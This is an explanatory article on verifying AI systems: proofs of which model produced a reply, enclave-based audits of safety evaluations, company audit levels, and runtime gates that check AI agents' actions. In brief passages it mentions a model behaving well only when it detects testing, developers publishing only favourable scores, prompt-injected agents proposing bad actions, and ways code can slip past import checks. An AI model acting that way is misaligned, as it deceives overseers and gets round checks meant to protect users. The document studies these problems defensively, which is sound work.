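Sable, from the company MoonMath.ai, keeps the whole-number approach but proves more about the reply. Its proof covers every generated token, the stopping rule and, if the service uses random sampling, each random choice. The seed for those choices depends on a number the customer supplies, so the provider can't keep trying until it gets the reply it wants. The check would also fail if the provider cut off the end of a reply.

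| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Main model tested | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Parameters used per token | About 17 billion | About 32 billion |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Tokens proved per second | 17 alone, 111 in a batch of 24 | 44 alone, 65 in a batch of four |
| Proof size | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Checking time on one processor core | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
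| Top choice matches the ordinary model | 91–93% of positions | 86% of positions |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The speeds come from different GPUs, and Sable's are for texts of 4,096 tokens. Solberg estimates that proving a text of that length costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. Generating the proof took 41 to 50 times as long as running the whole-number model.

The larger number of mismatches doesn't necessarily make Sable's models much worse at useful tasks. Its whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Two models can often reach the same answer in different words. These results make the whole-number approach more plausible for a real service, although customers would still need to know they were getting that version.

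Sable's main weakness is that its proofs reveal some information about the computation. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to expose a closed model's weights. Sable therefore suits open-weight models. With these models, customers also don't need the provider or a trusted third party to tell them which model a commitment represents, because anyone can download the weights and calculate the commitment.

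### Cheaper checks for people with the weights

Someone who has a copy of the weights can often avoid these large proofs. In the *Maverick* protocol (2026), the customer's computer runs part of the model, sends the large matrix multiplications to a server, and checks the results. The protocol was tested on Llama 4 but is otherwise unrelated to Meta's model of the same name.

The check is a cheaper version of the matrix test above. In its basic form, the customer chooses a secret random row of numbers $r$ and calculates $q = rW$ in advance. When the server returns $y$ as the product of $W$ and an input $x$, the customer tests whether

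$$r \cdot y = q \cdot x$$

For an $n \times n$ matrix, this takes $2n$ multiplications instead of $n^2$. Preparing $q$ normally requires reading the entire model, but *Maverick* needs only a few rows of a matrix and can refresh the check in about 1.5 seconds. The customer's computer used at most 7 GB of memory in the tests, and the server did no work beyond running the model. However, the result convinces only the customer who holds the secret numbers, so a regulator couldn't rely on it later as it could on a FlashProve proof.

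Activation fingerprints are another option. While a model runs, the provider saves a compressed record of some of its activations, the intermediate numbers that pass between layers. An auditor runs the same text through their own copy of the model and compares the records. Rounding causes small differences, so the auditor has to decide how large a difference to accept. The result is statistical evidence, while Sable's proof establishes that the whole-number calculation was exact.

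TOPLOC makes its fingerprints by hashing features of the activations, while DiFR multiplies the activations by random numbers to produce a much shorter list. According to the summary published by MATS, a research training programme, DiFR could distinguish 4-bit copies of a model from the original almost perfectly using two output tokens, and it sent 25–75% less data than existing methods.

Another approach is to have several providers run the same request. If their results differ, they compare records to find where the disagreement began, and a referee repeats the disputed step. This takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but it requires identical arithmetic on every machine and at least one honest provider with the weights.

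Some systems combine sampling with a model that uses whole-number arithmetic. One of them, SLP, reduces the computation needed for the proof, but Song notes that its prototype is not zero-knowledge and that the proof still covers the whole-number model rather than the floating-point model a service normally runs.

Fingerprints require the model's weights, the full text it received (including hidden instructions), and sometimes the random seed. The provider of a closed model could give all of this to a trusted auditor, who could check a sample of replies with far less computation than FlashProve needs. But customers would have to trust the auditor's report.

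## Attestable Audits: proving that a safety evaluation was run as stated

Knowing which model wrote a reply is more useful to a customer who also knows how that model behaves. Most public evidence of a model's behavior comes from evaluation reports and model cards, the documents developers publish alongside their models. In *From Claims to Compliance*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Mahule graded how well such documents support 412 of their claims. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project that began at Stanford.

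| | Well supported | In between | Unsubstantiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 38.1% | 41.8% | 20.1% |
| Safety claims | 26.3% | 45.6% | 28.1% |

Mahule's three-point scale, which follows OECD policy, rates how well a claim is supported and can't show whether it is true. A developer may have run an excellent safety test but left out the details, or described a misleading test at length. Mahule puts the share of well-supported claims between 33.5% and 42.8%, but that range reflects only which claims happened to be in the sample, and another grader might have rated the same claims differently.

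Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined whether outsiders could validate developers' claims using only what the developers had released with them. Of 61 claims from 12 model creators, 21% could be validated this way. The others mostly failed because the wording was ambiguous, the test procedure was incomplete, or outsiders lacked necessary access. Better writing would fix the first two problems, but developers often have commercial reasons to withhold access.

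### Two secrets and one score

An evaluator with private test questions can send them to a closed model through the developer's API, but the developer then receives them in plain text. The alternative is to ask for the weights and run the test elsewhere. Trask, Messing and colleagues write in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that they know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's weights to keep a benchmark private.

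Evaluators keep questions secret because a model that has trained on them gets an inflated score. Trask, Messing and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of leaked questions in the training of about half of 31 models. A leak can be accidental, so an honest developer's promise not to store the questions may not prevent it. The public sees only the score and has to trust both the evaluator and the developer.

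Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, proposed running the test inside a TEE, also called an enclave, that neither side can look into. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Agree on the test.** The auditor settles the test code and questions with a regulator. The developer doesn't see them.
2. **Start the enclave.** It loads a public software image, creates a new pair of keys and issues an attestation that includes the public key.
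3. **Load both secrets.** The developer and the auditor each check the attestation. The developer then encrypts the model so that only this enclave can read it, and the auditor does the same with the code and questions.
4. **Run the test.** The enclave decrypts everything and runs the test in a sandbox, so that malicious code from either side can't interfere with the enclave's own records.
5. **Sign the score.** The hardware signs a statement that links the score to the model and the test. The enclave publishes the statement in a transparency log and shuts down.

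In outline, the statement is

$$A = \mathrm{Sign}\big(\text{measurement},\ H(\text{model}),\ H(\text{test code and questions}),\ \text{score}\big)$$

where the measurement identifies the enclave's own software. Readers learn the score but not the weights or the questions. The paper's simplified pseudocode leaves the score out of the signed data, although the text says that the statement covers it. A real system would have to include it, because otherwise whoever runs the machine could publish a different score beside a valid signature.

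### What the prototype cost

The team built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. They used a 4-bit copy of the small model Llama-3.1-8B so that it would fit in memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: the multiple-choice test MMLU; XSum, which asks for summaries of news articles; and ToxicChat, which includes attempts to provoke offensive replies. For comparison, they ran the same tests on an ordinary processor and, with a 16-bit copy of the model, on a GPU.

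| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU. The paper gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this ratio is for the ordinary processor. The enclave's cost works out to about 48 times the GPU's.

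Developers can also compress a model inside an enclave and get a signed statement that links the original to the copy. This would spare outsiders from repeating the difficult conversion. But the score still comes from the compressed copy, so a company that serves the original would be advertising a result from a slightly different model.

Nitro also requires a lot of trust in Amazon, which supplies the hardware, signs the attestations and runs the cloud. Imamura (2026) notes in *Attestable Audit* that Nitro Enclaves depend on the hypervisor, unlike the TEEs built into Intel and AMD processors. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several kinds of hardware, so that readers can choose which signature to believe. But a flaw in any one kind of hardware could expose the weights and the questions.

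### From GPT-2 to Gemini

The first trial between two organisations took place in 2024, when OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, worked with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report that they tested GPT-2, an old public model, on only five rows of a biology dataset. The whole process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Moving the data and running the test took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the computation.

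*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a test that involved real secrets on both sides. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models, ran on an Nvidia H100 GPU in a Google Cloud enclave. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the auditing institute AVERI tested it with unreleased prompts from the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. Google's announcement gave no scores, so the pilot is better evidence that the method works than that the model is safe.

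The two sides also wanted to hide parts of their code, which makes it harder for each to rule out theft by the other. PySyft, OpenMined's software, lets them black out sensitive passages if the hidden code calls only functions on an approved list. The list allows adding two arrays of numbers, for example, but not opening a network connection. Both sides must approve the code before it runs.

However, an approved list can't be used to check what the results contain. If an evaluator's hidden code could return thousands of numbers, some of them might be the model's weights. Releasing only a few aggregate scores greatly reduces how much of the weights could leak this way.

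Trask, Messing and colleagues argue that the secrets are safe unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. This is less reassuring when Google's cloud hosts a test of Google's model, because the evaluators are trying to keep their questions from the company with physical access to the machine. The attacks on AMD and Intel processors showed that physical access can be enough to extract secrets without the chip maker's help. A different cloud provider could host the enclave, but Google would then have to trust that provider not to attack the machine and take the weights.

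Imamura proposes a related method for secret source code. One enclave compiles the code and signs a statement linking the source to the finished program. Another runs automated security checks on the same source and signs the results. A user could then confirm that a server's program came from code that passed the checks, without seeing the code. This could help with the closed-source parts of WhatsApp's servers, but the prototype only ran a basic security scanner on a Python script.

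#### The price of confidentiality has fallen

Schnabl and colleagues expected that a GPU version might reduce the overhead to about fivefold. It now appears to be far lower. Trask, Messing and colleagues put it below 5% for the H100, citing NVIDIA. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly steady slowdown, although the larger of two models reached its limit at fewer simultaneous requests in confidential mode. On the newer Blackwell GPUs, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that well-tuned software runs almost as fast in confidential mode as outside it.

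Model size is a bigger obstacle than speed. The Gemini pilot used a machine with one GPU, but the largest models need many. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warned in 2024 that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal details of a model spread across them.

### Proving a score without trusting a chip

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) had already shown how to prove a model's evaluation score with zero-knowledge proofs. The developer commits to the model's weights, proves that this model gave each answer, and publishes the proofs with the score.

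The proofs were far too slow for large models. One took about three seconds for a small image classifier but 2,781 seconds, or 46 minutes, for a language model with only 250,000 parameters. The language model also needed a separate proof for every token it wrote. Even a multiple-choice test with 500 questions and one-token answers would have taken

$$500 \times 2{,}781\ \text{seconds} \approx 16\ \text{days}$$

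unless several computers shared the work. Llama-3.1-8B has about 32,000 times as many parameters.

Proofs have become much faster since then. In Anthropic's tests with Llama 4 Maverick, FlashProve loaded the weights onto one H100 a layer at a time and proved 111 tokens per second in batches. At that speed, 100,000 tokens of test questions would take about 15 minutes. The default one-token proof is enough for a multiple-choice answer, but the score would apply to the whole-number version of the model.

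Zero-knowledge proofs can hide the model's weights from the evaluator, but not the test questions from the developer, who has to run the model on them to produce the proofs. The method therefore suits public benchmarks, while evaluators with secret questions still need an enclave or a developer they trust.

### What a signed score can answer

| Question | Does a signed score answer it? |
|---|---|
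| Did this test run on this model? | Yes, if the hardware and the enclave's software are sound |
| Is the test any good? | No |
| Is this the model customers now get? | Only if the service also proves which model it runs |
| Does the company keep its other safety commitments? | No |

A signed score can be genuine and still mislead. Imamura warns that a developer can run many audits and show only the favourable ones. Trask, Messing and colleagues mention a leading lab that tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the best result.

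To see how much this can matter, suppose a developer has 27 equally good versions, each with an even chance of getting any of 500 questions right. The standard deviation of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{500}} \approx 2.2\%$$

The best of 27 such scores averages 54.5% when the true level is 50%, a difference of about two standard deviations. An enclave would be correct to sign that score, because the evaluation did produce it.

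Imamura proposes that whoever relies on the results specify the audit in advance instead of accepting whatever the developer presents. A public log of every run would also help, but the machine's operator could cut the enclave's connection before it published a bad score. If the developer had to register the model's hash and the planned test beforehand, outsiders could at least see that a result was missing.

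A signature doesn't improve the test, as South and colleagues acknowledge. In the Llama prototype, the toxicity rates of 2.4% and 2.6% differ by a single reply out of 500, and a small automatic classifier decided which replies counted as toxic. The model could also have behaved well only because it detected that it was being tested. Keeping the questions secret makes such weaknesses harder to find, because outside experts can't read them. An evaluator could publish the questions after retiring the test, and anyone could then check them against the hash in the log.

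Schnabl and colleagues add a second enclave to check the model now in service. It answers customers' prompts and shuts down if the loaded model's hash doesn't match the audited model's. A model with matching weights may still behave differently if the company changes its hidden instructions, safety filters or tools, so the attestation would have to cover those as well.

### Auditing the company as well as the model

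Miles Brundage, first author on the 2020 report on verifiable claims, now works at AVERI, which ran one of the Gemini tests. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should examine a whole company, because a correct finding about one model can give a false picture of the overall risk. The public product may be well controlled while staff use a more capable internal model with fewer restrictions. A company may also protect its API but leave the weights exposed to thieves, who could then run the model without safeguards.

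The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to show how much confidence an audit justifies:

| Level | Typical length | What auditors get | What they may still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks | API access to several versions, some internal documents | Differences between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Deeper access to models, decision records, interviews across several teams | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
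| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Compromised monitoring systems or hardware suppliers | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Attested hardware, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways to evade detection | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues called the cost estimates very uncertain. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if companies and funders invested soon.

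An attested score would be useful evidence at any of these levels, especially if the developer might report false results. It could replace some of the work at AAL-2, where auditors repeat a sample of the developer's own tests to check that it ran them as described. But auditors at that level also check whether staff followed the release rules. An enclave can confirm that a model passed a test before its release date, but auditors have to read the decision records and interview people to learn whether a manager ignored a warning or lowered the pass mark to meet a deadline.

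Outside reviewers also have to judge arguments, because developers increasingly present a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptably low. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's published argument that a model was incapable of scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals. The reviewers found substantive new concerns that affected how far decision-makers could rely on the argument. Signing every test result in the document would not have revealed a gap in its reasoning.

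Even at AAL-4, auditors combine technical checks with more human scrutiny: several independent audit teams, surprise visits and rewards for whistleblowers. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company chooses to show them. Brundage and colleagues say that if a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

Auditors need checking too, because an auditor who hopes for more work from a company, or continued access to its models, has a reason to go easy on it. For AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would therefore require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditors. They called for progress by the end of 2026 on alternative ways to pay auditors.

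## Gates on AI agents: checking each action before it takes effect

An audit takes weeks or months, but an AI agent with access to a bank account can send a bad payment in a second. A runtime gate checks each action when the agent requests it, then either blocks the action or lets it proceed with a signed receipt. Gates can also control connections, as when an iPhone doesn't send a prompt to an unlisted server. Some proposals for international agreements would build gates into AI chips.

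A gate on an agent is of little use unless it meets three conditions. Every relevant action must pass through it, because an agent that has the bank password can bypass a gate on payments. The agent must not be able to change the gate, its rules or its stored data. The gate must fail closed, so that payments stop if it crashes or can't access its rules.

### One payment, step by step

Suppose a company's purchasing agent wants to pay a supplier 900 euros.

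1. **Request the payment.** The agent sends its request to the gate. It has no bank credentials of its own.
2. **Put the request into a standard form.** The gate rewrites it as a fixed list of fields: the operation, the payee's account, the amount in cents, the currency, the agent's identity and a single-use request number. "900 euros" and "EUR 900.00" both become 90000.
3. **Hash it.** The gate calculates $h = H(\text{standard form})$.
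4. **Check the policy.** The gate confirms that the finance department signed the policy, then applies the policy to the request.
5. **Write the receipt.** The gate signs its decision and adds it to a log. Each receipt contains the hash of the one before:

$$\rho_i = \mathrm{Sign}\big(h_i,\ H(\text{policy}),\ \text{decision},\ \text{time},\ H(\rho_{i-1})\big)$$

6. **Pay or stop.** If the decision was no, nothing happens. If it was yes, the payment service hashes the payment it is about to send and compares the result with the receipt. If someone has changed the account number since the check, the hashes differ and the service refuses. The gate then logs the outcome.

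The request number prevents the agent from using one approval twice. Without it, two payments of 900 euros to the same supplier would have the same hash.

What this achieves depends on the policy. With a limit of 1,000 euros per payment, the agent can make ten payments of 900 euros, and the gate will correctly issue ten receipts for a total of 9,000 euros. A daily limit on the running total works better. If $S$ is the amount already spent and $a$ is the new payment, the gate requires

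$$S + a \le 1{,}000$$

The first payment passes, since $0 + 900 = 900$. The second would bring the total to 1,800, so the gate stops it.

To apply this rule, the gate has to store $S$ somewhere the agent can't write. It also has to handle requests one at a time. If it checked two simultaneous payments against the same starting total of zero, it would approve both.

### Rules that a gate can enforce

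Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules a gate can enforce if it sees only the steps a program takes and can only stop the program. They all have the form "this never happens", and computer scientists call them safety properties. Such a rule judges each run of the program separately and meets two further conditions:

$$\neg P(\tau) \Rightarrow \forall \sigma:\ \neg P(\tau\sigma)$$

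$$\neg P(\sigma) \Rightarrow \exists i:\ \neg P(\sigma[..i])$$

$P$ is true of a run that obeys the rule. In the first line, $\tau$ is a finite history and $\tau\sigma$ is that history followed by more steps, so the line means that later steps cannot undo a breach. In the second, $\sigma[..i]$ is the first $i$ steps of a run. This line means that every breach must become certain after some finite number of steps, so there is a step at which the gate can act.

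"The agent never spends more than 1,000 euros" meets both conditions, but "The agent eventually pays every invoice" doesn't, because an agent that hasn't paid today might still pay tomorrow. With a deadline, there would be a definite moment when the agent broke the rule, but the gate still couldn't enforce it, because time keeps passing after the agent is stopped. Schneider makes this point about a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. If the rule counted program steps instead of seconds, a gate could enforce it by halting the program.

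The same limit affects agents that trade with each other. In one of Schneider's examples, once a seller has accepted a payment, the only action it is allowed to take is delivering the service. A gate can enforce this rule, but the seller can still keep the money and do nothing. A more powerful monitor, which can act on a program's behalf as well as stop it, can enforce some rules that a gate can't.

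Leaks of information are harder to rule out. Whether an email reveals a secret depends partly on what the program would have written if the secret had been different, but a gate can check only what it did write. The gate can enforce a stricter rule, such as forbidding messages after the program has read a file, but this also blocks harmless messages. A gate that refused everything would satisfy every "never" rule, so a fair test must count the legitimate actions a gate blocks as well as the harmful ones.

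The rule must also cover every way of taking a forbidden action. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some deep inside it. A spending limit that covers only bank transfers would miss gift cards, subscriptions and purchases on credit.

### Recognising the same action in different forms

A coding agent can publish code with the command `git push origin main`. It can also run `bash -c "git push origin main"`, which does the same thing through a second program, or click a button in a browser. A gate that checks only for the exact command misses the other two. A gate that searches for dangerous words anywhere in a command would block `echo "kubectl delete namespace prod"`, which only prints those words.

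Wang (2026), in *CAVA*, proposes a standard form for agents' actions. CAVA converts each action $a$ into a record $C(a)$ with nine parts, including the tool, the operation, the type of risk, the systems affected, the target and whether anyone can reverse the action. It then hashes selected parts of the record in a fixed order:

$$F(a) = H(\mathrm{canon}(C(a)))$$

Policies and human approvals apply to this fingerprint instead of the original command. Wang describes a gate layered above CAVA in which an approval also specifies the agent, the session, the policy version and a time window, and lapses if any of these change.

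A payment gate would have to include the amount of money in the hash, or an approval for 90 euros would have the same fingerprint as one for 900. CAVA's record has no dedicated field for the amount, and Wang lists it as something to record "when available".

Wang tested CAVA on 96 scenarios, expanded into 384 variants. CAVA got a perfect score on all nine measures, including recognising rewritten commands, leaving harmless ones alone and detecting altered receipts. A filter that compared raw text scored zero on seven of the nine, and rules based on a command's first word scored zero on six.

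These results are weaker than they look. Wang wrote both the system and the test cases, and the comparison filters were too simple to pass some of the tests. Some measures also rest on very few cases, with 12 for rewritten commands and six for recognising risky patterns. Even if those six were a random sample, a system that was right only 61% of the time would have about a 5% chance of getting all six right. None of the nine measures covers speed. Wang presents the scores as a check on a small public collection of cases and wants outsiders to submit attempts to fool the system.

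CAVA can't determine what a private script such as `./release-prod.sh` does. Wang proposes marking the action as poorly understood and sending it for human review or a trial run in isolation. This is the right default for a gate that should fail closed, but a company with many private scripts would need many reviews or custom software to interpret the scripts. Wang's employer sells that kind of software and hasn't published the version it uses in production, so outsiders can't test it.

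Some systems report an agent's action only after it has happened, so CAVA can record the action but can't stop it. Wang's own installation for the coding tool Codex runs in this observation mode during normal development. In the tests of cloud commands, no command that would have changed a real system was carried out. Wang warns companies against selling such monitoring as enforcement.

### Binding the approval, the action and the history

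A standard form identifies the action but doesn't show that the agent stayed within its authority. The record described in *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) combines a contract, a history of events and the information needed to replay those events. The contract states who authorised the agent, what it may do and for how long. The replay information includes software versions and copies of external content the agent read, such as web pages.

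The system splits the work among four components. A planner, usually a language model, proposes an action. A gateway allows or denies it, an "effector" carries it out, and a recorder signs the history. Only the effector has the credentials to change anything, and it must wait for the recorder to confirm an entry before it acts. This separation is meant to limit the damage when text in a document hijacks the language model, which can happen without any visible change in the model itself. A hijacked planner can still propose bad actions, but only those within the contract can go through.

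Afterwards, a validator checks the whole record and issues a certificate only if it passes five tests:

- The execution started under a valid contract that nobody had revoked.
- Every action that changed something has a signed approval that covers it.
- Nothing changed as a result of a denied request.
- The signatures and the chain of hashes are intact.
- The replay information matches the hashes in the record.

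The prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds to each of three workloads, averaged over 1,000 trials:

| Workload | Direct tool calls | With Proof of Execution | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | 4.1 ms | 6.8 ms | 65.9% |
| Five steps in sequence | 18.4 ms | 20.9 ms | 13.6% |
| 50 actions in parallel | 61.2 ms | 63.9 ms | 4.4% |

The 65.9% matters less than it might seem, because a call to a language model commonly takes hundreds of milliseconds. A typical record of eight events compresses to only 1.1 KB, although copies of long documents can make it 10 to 100 times larger. These measurements come from a single computer, and a gateway with more complicated policies would take longer to decide.

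Rhodes and Kang also ran 10,000 trials each of two kinds of attack, one that skipped the gateway and one that altered the history. The validator rejected every attack and accepted all the genuine records. Rhodes and Kang say these results confirm that the mechanism works but don't measure its security, since the checks reject such records by construction. The simulated attackers who skipped the gateway still left an entry in the record, but an attacker with a stolen copy of the effector's credentials could act without leaving one, and the history would still pass the validator's checks.

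Their security theorem makes this dependence explicit. In simplified form, the chance that the validator accepts a record that breaks one of the system's guarantees is at most

$$\text{negligible} + \epsilon_{\text{missing}} + \epsilon_{\text{inputs}} + \epsilon_{\text{clock}}$$

The negligible term is the chance that someone breaks the signatures or hashes. The other terms are the chances that an action goes unrecorded, that the software uses an input it didn't declare, and that the recorder's clock is wrong. If there is a 1% chance that someone leaks the effector's password, the cryptography can't bring the total below 1%. A company could look for unrecorded payments by comparing the receipts with its bank statements, but only after the money had left its account.

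The theorem also assumes a single gateway and a recorder whose key is safe. A company that runs its own recorder could rewrite the entire history and sign it again. Outside witnesses who keep the latest hash, as in newer certificate logs, could detect this. The design requires changes to the same resource to happen in a definite order, which prevents two simultaneous payments from using the same starting total. But Rhodes and Kang haven't worked out how this applies to agents that have separate contracts and share one budget.

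### Programs that can only make requests

Agents often run small programs for individual steps, such as preparing a query or choosing which tool to call. If one can open a network connection itself, it can bypass the gate. *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* (McCann, 2026) tries to remove that ability. Each program, called an executor, can only return a list of requested actions. A separate interpreter checks the requests and carries out those it approves.

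An earlier version of the system enforced this by inspecting which software modules an executor imported. That catches accidents, but someone can evade it deliberately. While running, an executor could assemble the name of a web-request module from fragments of text, then call that module without importing it. McCann identifies five such methods. No analysis can correctly decide for every program whether it will do this, and an analysis strict enough to rule it out would also reject most ordinary executors.

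The new version compiles executors to WebAssembly, a format in which a program can call only its own functions and those it lists as imports. The system accepts an executor only if every import is on an approved list. Approved functions can handle data or record a request for an action, but cannot perform it. A certifier signs a hash of the program together with a hash of its classified imports. When the program loads, the gate checks the signature and independently rereads the imports.

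McCann built four executors. In the detailed results, checking a certificate took a median of 49 to 53 microseconds for the two full-sized executors, though the abstract gives 39 to 42. Running an executor took 256 to 398 microseconds, less than 0.4% of a 100-millisecond web request. Without a cache of compiled programs, each run took about 5.5 milliseconds. In 40 repeated runs with identical inputs, the executors always produced identical outputs.

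The tests covered speed, size and correct output, but not attempts to break out. The claim that executors can't act on their own therefore rests on McCann's handwritten proofs and on five components that must work correctly: the WebAssembly software, the approved functions, the list of those functions, the gate and the interpreter. People check the approved functions by reading their code. McCann classifies one of them, `log`, as harmless, but that depends on where the host writes the messages and who can read them.

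McCann also warns that someone who stole the certifier's key could get any program accepted. This seems too pessimistic, because the gate's second check should still reject a program with a forbidden import even if its signature is valid. The more serious risk is a function on the approved list that does more than described, because every certified program could use it.

An executor with a valid certificate can still cause harm through its requests. It could put a customer's password into a web address and request that the interpreter visit it, so the interpreter needs rules that catch this. It could also run forever, so it needs a separate limit on computing time. The method doesn't yet cover executors written in Elixir, the language of the existing system, because no compiler turns Elixir into WebAssembly. Those executors still rely on the older inspection.

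### Attaching a proof to the action

With all these systems, an outsider has to trust whoever runs the gate to have applied the rule correctly. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes that the agent attach a proof that its action satisfies the rule. The bank or other system that receives the request would check the proof and refuse the action if the proof was invalid.

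The first step is to turn the rule into arithmetic. Gabbay represents "true" as 0 and "false" as any positive number. The statement $x = y$ becomes $(x - y)^2$, which is 0 only if $x$ and $y$ are equal. "And" becomes addition, because a sum of non-negative numbers is 0 only if every number is 0. "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is 0 if any factor is 0. A check that a number is within a range gives 0 if it is and 1 if it isn't.

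Take a rule that the agent may pay only accounts 17 and 42, up to a total of 1,000 euros. Let $p$ be the payee, $a$ the amount, $t$ the old total and $u$ the new one. The rule becomes

$$(p-17)^2(p-42)^2 + (u-t-a)^2 + \mathrm{range}(u \le 1{,}000) = 0$$

A first payment of 900 euros to account 42 gives $0 + 0 + 0$, so it passes. A second identical payment brings the total to 1,800, so the range check adds 1 and the payment fails. If the agent claims the new total is still 900, the middle term becomes $(900 - 900 - 900)^2 = 810{,}000$, and the payment still fails.

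The agent could also give a false value for the old total $t$. The proof shows only that the numbers fit the rule, so the bank has to supply $t$ itself or have a commitment to it from someone it trusts.

For longer calculations, the proof must also cover the intermediate steps. In Gabbay's example, a table that contains only $2^2 = 4$ fails even though the answer is right, because it must also contain $2^1 = 2$ and $2^0 = 1$, with each line pointing to the one it depends on.

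A certificate would contain the action, the identity of the rule, the public data, details of the proof system and a short cryptographic proof. Some data could stay private, so an agent might show that a payment fits its company's budget without revealing the budget. For a rule as simple as the one above, a bank that has all the numbers might as well do the arithmetic itself. The method makes more sense when the rule depends on confidential records or a long calculation.

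So far this is only a design. Gabbay proves that the translation into arithmetic is correct but reports no measurements, and lists the computation needed to produce proofs as an open question. A real system would also need a compiler that translates each rule correctly, because a proof about a mistranslated rule would still pass verification.

### When the rule is wrong

The main objection to all these systems is that a receipt shows the gate applied a rule, but the rule may be bad. Suppose the finance department puts a fraudster's account on the approved list by mistake. The gate then allows a 900-euro payment to that account, and the receipt is valid. The designers accept this point. Wang writes that "a correctly attested action can still be a bad decision", and Rhodes and Kang note that a contract that permits harmful actions will produce valid records of harm. Gabbay says that mathematics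 alone can't close the gap between a formal rule and what people need from it.

One reply is that a rule is much easier to examine than an agent, because people can read a one-page spending policy but not a model's weights. Schneider adds that engineers can run a formal rule on test scenarios or analyse it with existing verification tools. They can also write several small rules instead of one large one, since a set of gates enforces all its rules together.

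A simple rule can also limit the damage from mistakes elsewhere. With a daily limit of 1,000 euros, the fraudster can't get more than that each day, however badly the agent judges the invoices. Once the company discovers its mistake, it can use the policy hash in the receipts to find every payment approved under the faulty list, though it may not recover the money.

Changes to the rules also need a gate, because someone could weaken them. Wang's test cases include commands that switch a policy to "allow all" or extend approvals to 30 days. CAVA treats these commands as risky actions, and Wang recommends that two people approve them.

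These replies are convincing for rules about amounts, accounts and permissions. They don't help much with an instruction such as "buy a laptop that suits our designer", where the agent can obey every limit and still buy the wrong thing. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that a credential verifying what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do. The paper lists checking an agent's intent as one of five gaps that no current technology or regulation resolves. A person can review important purchases, but the review uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

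Delegation is another of the five. If an agent creates ten helpers and each gets its own limit of 1,000 euros, the group can spend 10,000. Each helper should receive no more authority than the agent that created it, and the whole group's spending must be counted in one running total. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying such chains of authority. When agents share a key, a receipt that names the key can't show which of them made the request, and the same paper cites figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys.

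### What EU law will require of logs

The EU AI Act is less demanding. Its text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists the three purposes of these logs: to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, to help its provider monitor it after sale, and to help the organisations that use it monitor its operation.

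The duty doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed it to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

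Article 12 asks for a record of events, and doesn't mention signatures, hashes or a check before each action. A gate's receipts would provide stronger evidence, especially if outside witnesses kept the latest hash:

| | Log under Article 12 | Receipts from a gate, with outside witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| When the record exists | Possibly only after the action | Before the action |
| Does it show which rule allowed the action? | Not necessarily | Yes |
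| Can the company alter it later? | Perhaps, depending on its own controls | Not without breaking the chain of hashes |
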